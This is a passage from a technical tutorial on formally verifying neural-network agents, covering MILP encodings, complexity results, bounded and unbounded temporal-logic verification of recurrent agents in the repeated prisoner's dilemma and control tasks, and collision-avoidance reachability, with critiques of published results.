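If δ is 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = x, and the first then requires x ≥ 0. If δ is 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then requires x ≤ 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Stable ReLUs need no δ, so the program for the first version of our example, with o between 0 and 1, has no whole-number variables.

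The solver also receives the limits of the region and the constraint s ≤ 0, which states that the property fails. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property is proved. The version with o between −2 and 1 has one δ for each of its two ReLUs, which makes four combinations:

| δ₁ | δ₂ | Possible o | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 to −1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 to 0 | o + 1.1, at least 0.1 |
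| 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 1 | none | no solution |

No combination allows s ≤ 0, so the agent always cooperates.

Solvers avoid trying every combination by first letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1. The last two constraints then reduce to y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), which is CROWN's upper line. The tighter l and u are, the closer this line lies to the ReLU and the more combinations the solver can rule out early. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. When they calculated l and u for all possible images instead of the small region being checked, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting a one-time preparation.

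The encoding is exact only for functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. A network with tanh nodes requires an approximation.

### Why exact verification is hard

A network with n unstable ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it could have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. A better algorithm could skip most of them in many cases, but probably not in all, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired several flaws in it.

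The proof shows that neural networks can encode 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not A" as 1 − A. For a clause with terms p, q and r, it computes

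1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

This is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network then adds up the results, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

Since the inputs are real numbers, the construction also has to exclude values such as 0.5. Sälzer and Lange showed that the check used by Katz and colleagues accepted every value between 0 and 1, and replaced it with

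ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. An input that passes all these checks and produces the full total exists exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every 3SAT problem quickly. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because the verifier can then solve one linear program for each combination.

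These results describe the worst case. Katz and colleagues' method, Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs to ReLUs and splits a ReLU into cases only when it has to. In their experiments, it could ignore many of the ReLUs. Among other things, they proved that the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close enough and on a collision course.

The methods differ in whether they always reach a verdict:

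| Method | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | yes | no |
| CROWN and α-CROWN | yes | no |
| Interval bounds with input splitting | yes | not if the minimum of s is exactly 0 |
| β-CROWN with ReLU splitting | yes | yes |
| Mixed-integer linear program | yes | yes |
| Reluplex | yes | yes |

With a time limit, even a complete verifier leaves some questions unanswered.

### What a one-step proof leaves out

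A one-step proof covers every observation in the region, whether or not it can arise in play. If the region contains everything that can arise, the proof can also establish a property of the whole match. For example, the one-number agent with w = 0.9 defects if h′ = ReLU(0.9h + d) exceeds 0.01. After the opponent defects, d is 1, so h′ is at least 1 for every non-negative h. h is never negative, because it starts at zero and every later value is the output of a ReLU. The one-step proof therefore establishes "always punishes defection" for matches of any length.

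"Never defects first" is harder to prove this way. Suppose we require the agent to cooperate whenever d is 0 and h is between 0 and 1. A verifier will correctly return the counterexample h = 1, for which h′ is 0.9 and the agent defects. But h can be 1 only if the opponent has defected before, so the agent is not defecting first. The right region is just h = 0. We can identify that region when there is a single hidden number, but not when a network has hundreds of them.

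Even when the network has no hidden state, a box can contain impossible observations. For the network that Harper and colleagues trained, it could include an opponent with 3.7 defections, or totals that do not add up to the number of rounds played. A mixed-integer program can exclude both with extra constraints, but it cannot exclude histories that the agent's own behavior makes impossible unless someone has identified them.

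The proof also does not cover what happens after the action. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) points out that most methods verify neural networks in isolation rather than as part of a closed loop. Even if an ACAS Xu network always advises "strong right" in the required region, the two aircraft may still collide, depending on how quickly one turns and what the other does next. The advisory also helps determine which of the system's 45 networks makes the next decision, since each was trained for a particular previous advisory. To rule out a collision, a verifier has to calculate where both aircraft can be after the turn and then repeat the analysis with the next network.

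## Proving behavior over a fixed number of rounds

To repeat the analysis for each decision, a verifier needs a model of what happens between decisions. Hosseini and colleagues represent the state of the environment as a list of numbers x. Each agent has an observation function, which determines what that agent sees of x, and a network, which chooses the agent's action and updates any hidden state. A transition relation τ takes the state and the actions of all agents and returns the set of possible next states. A proof has to hold for every state in this set.

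### The repeated game as a closed loop

In the prisoner's dilemma with one neural agent, x can simply record the last round, with m for the agent's move and d for the opponent's (0 for cooperation, 1 for defection). If the agent now plays a, the relation is

τ((m, d), a) = {(a, 0), (a, 1)}

The two successors correspond to the opponent's two possible moves, as in the hand-checked model of tit-for-tat. A proof therefore covers every opponent, even one designed with full knowledge of the agent's weights. If a second network takes the opponent's place, τ returns a single state made up of the two networks' moves, and the proof applies only to that pair.

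Atoms can refer only to x, so x must contain everything the property depends on. To recognize a missing punishment from a single state, we can add e, the opponent's move one round before d. At each transition, the old d becomes the new e. The agent has failed to punish if e = 1 and m = 0. For "never defects first", we add f, which is 1 if the opponent defected in any round before the recorded one, and update it to max(f, d). The agent has defected first if m = 1 and f = 0. The observation function leaves out e and f, so adding them doesn't change how the agent plays.

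### All paths and some path

With a fixed horizon of k rounds, "ALWAYS p" means that p is true after each of the k rounds. A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) has to hold on every path. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) uses a bounded form of computation tree logic (CTL), which can also express that at least one path satisfies a property.

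| Formula | True in a state if |
|---|---|
| AXᵏ p | p is true after k steps on all paths from that state |
| EXᵏ p | p is true after k steps on at least one path from that state |

"Always punishes defection" for k rounds becomes

AX¹ q AND AX² q AND … AND AXᵏ q, where q is (e < 0.5 OR m > 0.5)

The operator EX can express whether an opponent is able to repair the relationship after a defection:

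AX¹ (d < 0.5 OR EX¹ (m < 0.5) OR … OR EXᵏ (m < 0.5))

This formula requires that, if the opponent defects in the first round, some continuation leads the agent to cooperate within the next k rounds. The one-number agent with w = 0.9 satisfies it for k = 45, because an opponent that cooperates from then on regains the agent's cooperation after 44 rounds of punishment. With w = 1, the formula is false for every k. LTL's "EVENTUALLY (agent cooperates)" would be too strong because it would have to hold even if the opponent kept defecting.

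### Unrolling the loop into a linear program

Akintunde and colleagues verify such formulas by negating the property and searching for a violation with a mixed-integer linear program. The program contains one copy of the network per round, encoded as for a single decision, and connects the state after each round to the next round's observation. The encoding requires the transition relation to be piecewise linear and to give each state and action at most b successors. In the prisoner's dilemma, b is 2.

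There are two ways to encode the choice among successors. The monolithic encoding puts all paths into one program, with b binary variables per round to select the successor. The compositional encoding writes a separate program for each path, up to bᵏ in total, but these can be solved in parallel, and the search for a safety violation can stop at the first counterexample.

The size of the monolithic program depends on the operator. To refute "on all paths", the solver needs to find only one bad path, so the program's size grows in proportion to k·b. To refute "on some path", the solver has to show that every path fails, so the program must contain all of them and its size grows in proportion to k·bᵏ.

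For a prisoner's dilemma that always starts in the same state, the compositional encoding amounts to trying every history. Fixing the opponent's moves also fixes everything the agent observes, which leaves no unknowns for the solver. Linear programming becomes useful when a single path still contains infinitely many cases, for instance when the starting positions cover a range.

Akintunde and colleagues tested both encodings on FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a 3 × 3 grid of ice with two holes. The agent may slip, so each move can go in the chosen direction or to either side of it. The agent's network had two hidden layers of 32 nodes. With the compositional encoding, they proved that the agent avoids the holes for ten steps however it slips. The proof took 111 seconds. Each of the last few steps roughly tripled the time, just as each step triples the number of paths. Interval bounds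 alone ruled out every path, so the solver was not needed. The monolithic encoding took 58 minutes for eight steps and exceeded the one-hour limit at nine. The agent did not satisfy a stronger property, which also required it to reach the goal at step k, and the compositional encoding found the counterexamples in less than half a second.

The ranking was reversed for VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft is near. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 nodes. The other aircraft flies level, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate. At the start, the pilot's aircraft is 129 to 133 feet above the other and descending. The property requires the two to be more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds. For an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the property held at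 each of the first ten seconds. The monolithic encoding proved it for k = 10 in 0.48 seconds, while the compositional one took 170 seconds. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the verifier found a case in which the aircraft are only 97.7 feet apart after three seconds.

Akintunde and colleagues attribute the difference to how tight the bounds are. A monolithic program needs ranges that cover all possible next states at once. In FrozenLake, the state has one number per tile, which is 1 if the agent is there. After a slip that could lead to any of three tiles, each of the three numbers ranges from 0 to 1, so the ranges also allow an agent on all three tiles or on none. In the flight model, the three accelerations lead to similar altitudes, so the ranges stay narrow except near the border between safe and unsafe starts. At a descent rate of 40 feet per second, the monolithic encoding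 took 29 minutes for k = 10, and at 43.5 neither encoding finished within an hour.

The pilot in VerticalCAS can choose any acceleration in an interval, but the model allows only three evenly spaced values, so the proofs do not cover the values in between. A prisoner's dilemma model does not have this limitation, because the opponent has only two moves.

### How hard the bounded problem is

Verifying bounded CTL is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Akintunde and colleagues prove this by encoding logical puzzles such as "for every A there is a B such that, for every C, all these clauses are true". Each step of the environment sets one variable, with one branch for true and one for false. AX expresses "for every" and EX expresses "there is". After the last step, the network counts the true clauses, much as in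 the construction for a single decision.

They also show that the problem is in coNEXPTIME, which means that a computer given the right evidence can confirm a "no" answer in exponential time. Here the evidence is a solution to the monolithic program, which may itself be exponentially large. The problem's exact difficulty could lie anywhere between the two results.

If the property only requires every state on every path to be safe for k steps, the problem is coNP-complete. A counterexample is one starting state and one path, which a computer can check by replaying k rounds. Finding a counterexample for a single decision is already NP-complete, so several rounds are no harder than one in terms of complexity class. This applies to "never defects first" and "always punishes defection", because e and f turned both into conditions on single states. Running time still grows with k because each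 round adds another copy of the network.

### Bound propagation through time

Akintunde and colleagues' agents have no hidden state, but Hosseini and colleagues also handle recurrent networks by combining two algorithms. Bound propagation through time starts with a box that contains all initial states and hidden states. It passes the box through the networks and the transition relation to get a box for the next round, then repeats. Each round takes about the same amount of computation, but any error in one round's box carries over to the next. In the small recurrent network from the first section, such errors raise the upper bound on z by 1 at every step, although z stays at 0.

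Interval bounds fail even sooner when moves are yes-or-no. Suppose we use them to check that the one-number agent with w = 0.9 always punishes. After the first round, d ranges from 0 to 1 because the opponent may have cooperated or defected. The agent's new hidden number then also ranges from 0 to 1, so the bounds allow the agent to cooperate or defect. The next box therefore includes e = 1 and m = 0, a missing punishment that the agent never produces. Using separate boxes for d = 0 and d = 1 would solve the problem, but the number of boxes would double every round.

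The other algorithm, recursive MILP, is exact. For each round, it adds one more copy of the networks and the transition relation to the previous round's constraints, until it reaches the horizon. The number of variables grows only linearly with the number of rounds.

Hosseini and colleagues first try bound propagation. If it can't prove the property, they use its ranges to simplify the linear program. Even loose ranges can show that a ReLU is stable and needs no yes-or-no variable. In the small network, y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the sum lies between 0 and 2, so y₂ equals x₁ + x₂. This removes one of the three yes-or-no variables per step, so three steps need six instead of nine, and the number of combinations falls from 512 to 64.

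To measure the benefit, Hosseini and colleagues trained a network with two recurrent layers of 32 nodes to play Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land in unpredictable wind. They checked whether the craft's tilt is within a given limit after t steps, and compared running times with those of two earlier methods. The first, published by Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues in 2019, converts the recurrent network into a much larger feed-forward one before verifying it. The second, by Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), is equivalent to recursive MILP without bound propagation. The table gives the range of running times in seconds for three tilt limits.

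| Steps | Conversion to feed-forward | Recursive MILP alone | With bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,972 to 8,649 | 78 to 84 | 50 to 56 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392 to 2,241 | 396 to 553 |

At five steps, the combined method was about 150 to 170 times as fast as the 2019 method. Hosseini and colleagues also claim a roughly tenfold speedup over recursive MILP alone at the longer horizons, but their figures show a speedup of only 3.5 to 4 times at ten steps. The gain was much larger at one and two steps, where bound propagation alone was enough to settle every question within a tenth of a second.

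Lunar Lander has only one agent, so for a multi-agent test Hosseini and colleagues used Simple Spread, in which two or four agents try to occupy an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent had its own recurrent network with two layers of eight nodes and could start anywhere in a square. One property required the first agent to reach a landmark and stay there, and the other required it to keep returning to one, with a limit of up to nine steps on each "eventually" and "always". The running time grew almost exponentially with this limit. The paper reports that only the property about staying at a landmark was true, but an agent that satisfies it must also satisfy the one about returning, so the two labels were probably swapped.

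### Collision avoidance among several policies

When learned policies control several vehicles, engineers usually use reachability analysis, which computes the set of possible states at each step. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) makes this faster by computing a separate set for each agent. The paper tests the method on a line of vehicles. Each network sees only its own vehicle and the one ahead, so each calculation involves two vehicles, however long the line is.

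For five vehicles, the calculation took 21 seconds. Treating the whole line as one system took more than 11 hours and gave the same bounds. The paper also reports the possible distances and speeds of nine vehicles over five steps, or half a second of driving. The networks had two hidden layers of 15 nodes. The method depends on each agent having few neighbors. If every agent observes every other, as in many social dilemmas, each agent's calculation has to include them all.

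Forward analysis has another weakness when agents avoid each other. A robot may avoid an obstacle by passing it on the left or the right, but a single convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) explains that working backward from the obstacle can avoid this problem. The verifier computes all the states from which the policy would steer into the obstacle, and the robot is safe if it doesn't start in any of them. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) reports such a proof for a simplified ground robot, where forward analysis had failed.

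When two agents are moving, each is an obstacle to the other and follows its own policy. So in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) track one agent's position relative to the other's. Wherever the agents are, they collide when this relative position falls inside a fixed square around zero. The method computes a polygon containing all the relative positions that could lead to a collision in the next step, solving one mixed-integer linear program for each side. If the polygon lies entirely within the collision square, agents that are apart now will still be apart after the next step. The same argument applies at every later step, so the proof has no time limit.

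Dong and colleagues trained two networks on a million examples to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, an established collision avoidance algorithm. The networks copied it closely, but the pair failed the check because the polygon extended beyond the collision square. Simulations also produced actual collisions in the next step when one agent was to the lower right of the other, so loose bounds alone do not explain the failure. These results allowed for errors of up to 0.5 in each measured coordinate, which is half the distance that counts as a collision.

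Even when a pair fails, the agents can use the polygon to check whether their estimated positions rule out a collision in the next step. The polygon took 11 seconds to compute, and each check then takes about 1.4 milliseconds. Dong and colleagues also traced the dangerous positions back over five steps, using each polygon as the collision region when computing the polygon for the step before.

For more than two agents, Dong and colleagues check each pair separately. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and checking each pair took about 320 seconds with networks of two hidden layers of 20 nodes. Checking all of them would take four hours on one machine, or a few minutes if all pairs run in parallel. This was only a test of speed, since they had not trained these agents to avoid each other. Checking pairs works because a collision always involves exactly two agents. It would also work for a rule such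 as "never fine a player who has not defected", but not for a rule that the group as a whole must leave enough apples to regrow.

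## Proving behavior in a game with no fixed end

A proof that an agent won't defect first in 20 rounds doesn't rule out a first defection in round 21. For example, an agent could add 1 to its hidden number in every round and defect once the number exceeds 20. A verifier with a horizon of 20 would correctly prove that this agent doesn't defect first within those rounds, but the agent would defect in round 21 against an opponent that had always cooperated. Training on 21-round matches would reward this behavior, because nobody can punish a defection in the last round. Raising the verifier's horizon to 100 would still leave every round after the 100th unverified.

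This gap matters because reciprocity makes the most sense in games with no known last round. Dong and colleagues' collision check has no time limit because the same one-step argument applies wherever the two agents are. This kind of argument is harder to make for an agent with a hidden state, since it can act differently in round 1,000 than in round 10 even if it observes the same thing in both.

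### Why no algorithm can settle every case

Hosseini and colleagues prove that verifying recurrent agents against formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL) is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every agent and every formula, however long it runs.

One way to see why is to build an agent that runs a computer program, one instruction per round. The program needs only two whole numbers, called counters, and instructions that add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line if it is zero. Such programs can compute anything that a computer can. A recurrent ReLU network can store the counters in two hidden numbers and use one more hidden number for each line of the program, which is 1 if that line is the current one and 0 otherwise. To test whether a counter c is zero, the network computes ReLU(1 − c), which is 1 if c is zero and 0 if c is 1 or more. To combine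 two conditions a and b, each 0 or 1, it computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent cooperates while the program runs and defects when the program stops. The agent satisfies "never defects first" if and only if the program runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether a program runs forever for all programs, so no verifier can decide "never defects first" for all recurrent agents. There is also no general way to calculate how many rounds would be enough to check, because a verifier could then decide the property by checking that many.

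The argument needs counters that can grow without limit. A real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so the agent has finitely many states and the question is decidable in principle. But 16 hidden numbers of 32 bits each have about 10^154 possible combinations, so in practice a verifier for endless play has to return "unknown" for some agents.

### Bounded search, lassos and invariants

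Hosseini and colleagues use three methods, each of which can settle some questions about endless play.

Bounded search checks the first k rounds, as in the previous section. It disproves "always p" if it finds a violation in those rounds. It can also prove "eventually p" if p becomes true within k rounds on every path.

Lasso search looks for a path that returns to an earlier state with the same hidden state. If the opponent repeats the moves it made between the two visits, play can go around this loop forever. If p is false on the whole path, including the loop, then "eventually p" is false. The name comes from the shape of the path, a straight piece leading into a loop.

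An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system never leaves. Showing that p is true in all of these states proves "always p" for matches of any length. Showing that p is false in all of them refutes "eventually p".

| Method | Always p | Eventually p | q until p | q release p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded search | refute | prove | prove or refute | prove or refute |
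| Lasso search | neither | refute | refute | refute |
| Inductive invariant | prove | refute | refute | prove |

An entry means the method can succeed for some formulas of that form. Lasso search has an entry under "release" but adds little there, because every violation of a release formula appears in a finite stretch of play, where bounded search can find it.

"Always punishes defection" is an "always" formula, so only an invariant can prove it for endless play. "Never defects first" also needs an invariant if the model covers every opponent, although it is a release formula and the table suggests that bounded search might be enough. Bounded search can prove such a formula only if the releasing event, here the opponent's first defection, happens within k rounds on every path. If the model forced the opponent to defect by round 30, checking 30 rounds would be enough. But a model that covers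 every opponent includes one that cooperates forever, and on that path the agent's obligation to cooperate never ends.

Lasso search can refute forgiveness without a deadline, a property that the one-number agent with w = 1 violates. After a single defection, the agent's hidden number h stays at 1 while the opponent cooperates. The state soon repeats, and the agent defects at every step of the loop, which refutes the property. With w = 1.1, the agent is just as unforgiving, but h grows from 1 to 1.1, 1.21 and so on, so no state ever repeats and lasso search returns "unknown". An invariant can still refute the property in this case, because once h is at least 1 it stays at least 1, and the agent defects whenever h is at least 1.

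### A recurrent agent that reciprocates

A slightly different one-number agent shows how invariants prove reciprocity. In every round it computes

h′ = ReLU(0.5h + d)

where d is 1 if the opponent defected in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The agent defects if h′ is at least 0.6, and h starts at zero. After a single defection by the opponent, h′ is 1 and the agent defects. If the opponent then cooperates, h′ falls to 0.5 and the agent cooperates again. Two defections in a row raise h′ to 1.5, and the agent then defects for two rounds, since one round of cooperation only lowers h′ to 0.75.

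The proof of "never defects first" uses the set that contains only h = 0. The agent's h starts at 0. As long as the opponent has not defected, d is 0 and h′ = ReLU(0.5 × 0 + 0) = 0, so h stays at 0. Since 0 is less than 0.6, the agent cooperates in every round up to and including the one in which the opponent first defects.

The other two properties must also hold after defections, so proving them requires a larger set, the range from 0 to 2, which contains the start. If h is in this range, h′ is at least 0 and at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so h never leaves it. After a defection, h′ = 0.5h + 1 is at least 1, which is above 0.6, so the agent always punishes. After two rounds in which the opponent cooperated, h has halved twice and is at most 0.5, so the agent forgives within two rounds, whatever the opponent did before. No proof with k = 1 is possible, because an agent that has seen two defections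 in a row still defects after one round of cooperation.

Each of these arguments involves at most two updates of the network, but the conclusions hold for matches of any length. With an invariant set, a verifier can return to the methods for single decisions. It checks that the starting states are in the set, that one step from any state in the set stays in it, and that no state in the set breaks the property.

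Invariants can also handle imperfect observation. Suppose the agent may read a cooperative move as any d between 0 and e. Under mutual cooperation, h can then rise above zero, but it stays at or below 2e, because 0.5 × 2e + e = 2e. The agent cooperates as long as 2e is below 0.6, so "never defects first" holds for any sequence of misreadings with e below 0.3. With e = 0.301, the agent can defect first. If it reads every cooperative move as 0.301, it still cooperates in round nine, where h′ is about 0.5996, but defects in round ten, where h′ is about 0.6008, so a bounded proof for nine rounds would miss the defection.

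Of the other two properties, punishment is unaffected by such errors as long as the agent reads real defections correctly. Forgiveness within two rounds is more fragile, because the misreadings add to what remains of earlier defections. After two cooperative rounds, the invariant allows h to be as high as 0.5 + 1.5e, which is below 0.6 only if e is below about 0.067. Allowing three rounds raises the limit on e to 0.2.

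This is consistent with the earlier argument that no deterministic agent can satisfy both main formulas if moves can be misread. That argument requires a cooperative move that looks exactly like a defection, and here a misread cooperation never looks like more than e.

### Finding invariants automatically

A person can guess an invariant for a single hidden number, such as the range from 0 to 2, but a trained network may have hundreds of hidden numbers. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) did not need invariants in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* because they covered only bounded runs, unrolling the network into one copy per step.

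In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) replaced the copies of the network with a single "snapshot". The snapshot takes the memory as an ordinary input and the time step, t, as another. An invariant limits the memory to a range that may depend on t. The resulting feed-forward network has only one more node than the original, however many steps the property covers.

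One example is a network with one memory unit, which adds each input to its memory and replaces a negative total with zero. The inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. The invariant is that the memory before step t is at most 3(t − 1). This is true at the start, where the memory is zero. If it is true before step t, the memory after that step is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it is also true before the next step. The memory is therefore at most 12 before step five, so the output is at most 15 and cannot reach 16. Unrolling the network would have required five copies of it.

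To find such invariants, Jacoby and colleagues fill in a fixed template to get a candidate. A feed-forward verifier checks whether the candidate is an invariant and whether it is strong enough to prove the property. If either check fails, the program weakens or strengthens the candidate and tries again. On speaker-recognition networks, this method was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling.

The properties in their study still have a last time step, and the invariant in the example depends on it. The invariant's limit on the memory rises by 3 at every step and would allow an output of 18 in the sixth step, so it would not help in an endless game. An upper limit for endless play must stop rising, and whether our one-number agents have such a limit depends on w. If w is below 1, h never exceeds 1/(1 − w), which is 2 for w = 0.5 and 10 for w = 0.9. If w = 1, repeated defections can raise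 h without limit. Even then, the invariant h ≥ 0 is enough to prove that the agent always punishes, so not every property needs an upper limit.

In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) claimed the first sound algorithm for unbounded verification of recurrent agents. Hosseini and colleagues (2025) extended the range of formulas to full LTL and searched for invariants from two directions.

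The inner search starts with the initial states and adds the states that the system can reach after one round, then two, and so on. It succeeds when a round adds no new states. For the reciprocating agent under mutual cooperation, it succeeds at once because the hidden number starts at zero and stays there. If the opponent may defect, the search never succeeds. The hidden number can be 0 or 1 after one update and 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 after two, and each further update doubles the count of possible values.

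The outer search starts with every state in the model and calculates which states can follow. Suppose the model allows any h from 0 to 10. After one update h is at most 6, and after the next four updates it is at most 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25. Two rounds of cooperation reduce 2.25 to about 0.56, which is below 0.6, so this range is already small enough to prove forgiveness. The outer search covers only later rounds, so the verifier also has to check the first few rounds directly.

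Control theory has a related tool, the barrier function, which assigns each state a number whose sign shows whether the state belongs to the safe set. The function can be a neural network. Marzari and colleagues point out that a learned barrier function must itself be verified, by proving that the system never leaves the set it describes.

### Cart Pole and Pendulum

Hosseini and colleagues tested the search for invariants on Cart Pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They required the pole to stay within a given angle and the cart within one unit of the center, forever. The formula as printed limits the pole's lean in only one direction. The verifier looked up to nine steps ahead, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per question. The table's columns give the angle limit as labeled in the paper.

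| Recurrent network | 4.5° | 6° | 9° | 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 nodes | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| One layer of 32 nodes | proved | no verdict | violated | no verdict |
| Two layers of 16 nodes | proved | proved | proved | proved |

The verifier took two to three seconds per question for the smallest network and five to twelve for the two-layer network. The proof for the 32-node network took 41 seconds. The search at 9 degrees stopped at step eight, after 7,571 seconds, without finding an invariant. In this algorithm, that means it found a violation.

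The results for the network with 32 nodes cannot both be right, because a pole that never leans more than 4.5 degrees never leans more than 9 degrees either. For the smallest network, the search reported a violation of the 18-degree property at step one but a violation of the 4.5-degree property only at step two, although any lean that violates the first also violates the second. Both contradictions disappear if the angles are put in the opposite order, so the column labels were probably reversed.

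Three of the two-layer network's four proofs have another problem. They come from the outer search at its first step, which in the algorithm as printed means that every state in the model satisfied the property from the outset. But the stated cart positions run from −4.8 to 4.8, and the property allows only −1 to 1. Either the model covered fewer states than stated, or the table marks the wrong kind of invariant. The fourth proof comes from the inner search and does not have this problem. If the column labels are indeed reversed, this proof is for the strictest angle and implies the other three.

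The Pendulum task tests an "eventually" property. The agent applies torque to a hanging rod to swing it upright from an uncertain starting position. Hosseini and colleagues asked whether the free end always reaches a height of at least 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, where 1 is fully upright, searching up to 20 steps ahead. A network with one layer of ten nodes performed worst. With 20 nodes, each search took between 36 minutes and almost two hours. With two layers of ten nodes, one search took 8,626 seconds (about 2.4 hours) and the other three ran out of time. The researchers could not answer any of these questions with bound propagation alone.

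Any refutation by lasso in this experiment also needs checking. A lasso is a single path that returns to an earlier state, but the printed algorithm compares the sets of states that the system can reach at different steps and reports a lasso if two sets overlap. Sets can overlap even when no path loops. For example, a counter that starts anywhere from 0 to 5 and rises by 1 at each step is between 1 and 6 after one step. This range overlaps with the starting range, yet no path ever returns to an earlier value. Since the pendulum also starts from a range of positions, the same error could occur there. A linear program that requires one path to revisit its own state would avoid this error.

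In both environments, the proofs apply to a simplified version of the physics, because the linear program replaces sines and cosines with straight line segments. Each environment has only one agent. Hosseini and colleagues used only properties with a time limit in their multi-agent test, Simple Spread.

### Memories that no history produces

An invariant made of ranges usually contains states that can never occur, just as a box of observations for a single decision does. For the reciprocating agent, the range from 0 to 2 allows h = 2 even if the opponent has always cooperated, which causes a false alarm for "never defects first". Removing the false alarm requires adding to the invariant the condition that h = 0 if the opponent has never defected.

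Within the memory itself, too, separate ranges for two hidden numbers that always rise and fall together include impossible cases in which one is high and the other low. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) call a hidden state feasible if the agent can have it in a given situation under its trained policy. To measure how much feasibility matters for agents that cross a grid with obstacles, they counted how often the agent would choose an action that leads to a collision in selected situations. They did this first over hidden states drawn from the whole range, and then over those that were feasible or that a trained classifier judged feasible.

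| Grid | Hidden numbers | Violations, whole range | Violations, feasible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.44% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | about 13% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | under 1% |

On the smallest grid, where the feasible states could be determined exactly, using the whole range gave a violation rate more than 16 times the true rate. A verifier that returned counterexamples from the whole range would mostly return false alarms. It would still correctly find the policy unsafe, since some feasible states also lead to collisions. For a policy with no real violations, the same ranges could prevent the verifier from proving it safe.

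Finding the exact share of feasible hidden states that lead to a violation is #P-hard. It requires counting solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. An exact calculation using the classifier took more than 17 minutes on the 8 × 8 grid and had not finished after 45 minutes on the 16 × 16 grid. Marzari and Marchesini therefore propose sampling hidden states, which gives an estimate with a margin of error instead of a proof. Other researchers extract a small automaton from the network and verify the automaton.

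The classifier uses the histories that occurred in training to learn what is feasible. In a repeated game, an opponent can choose moves that never occurred in training and bring the agent's memory into a state missing from the training data. A proof that holds against every opponent has to cover that state, even if it is rare in ordinary play.

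## What a player or coalition can force

The proofs so far describe what a trained agent does against every possible opponent. Other properties concern what a player could force by choosing its moves well, such as whether the opponent can hold the agent's average score below 1 point per round, the score for mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent cannot do this if the agent chooses its moves freely, because a player that always defects gets 1 or 5 points in every round. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, an opponent that always defects can hold the average slightly below 1. The agent then gets 0 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of n − 1 points over n rounds.

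The tit-for-tat player with the secret sequence of twenty moves does far worse. It gets at most 60 points while the opponent plays the sequence, because tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent and the two players together get at most 6 points per round. If the opponent then always defects, it gets no points for the rest of a 200-round match, whereas mutual defection throughout would have earned it 200.

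### Two logics of ability

Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman designed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) for such statements. Its main operator is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a group of players, also called a coalition. As *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) explains, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ p is true if the players in A have a strategy that makes p true no matter what the others do. A strategy is a rule that picks a player's move in each situation. If the model keeps the agent's running total as part of its state, the statement about the opponent becomes

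⟨⟨opponent⟩⟩ NEXTⁿ (agent's total < n)

This formula belongs to ATL*, which allows any formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. Plain ATL allows only one temporal operator there.

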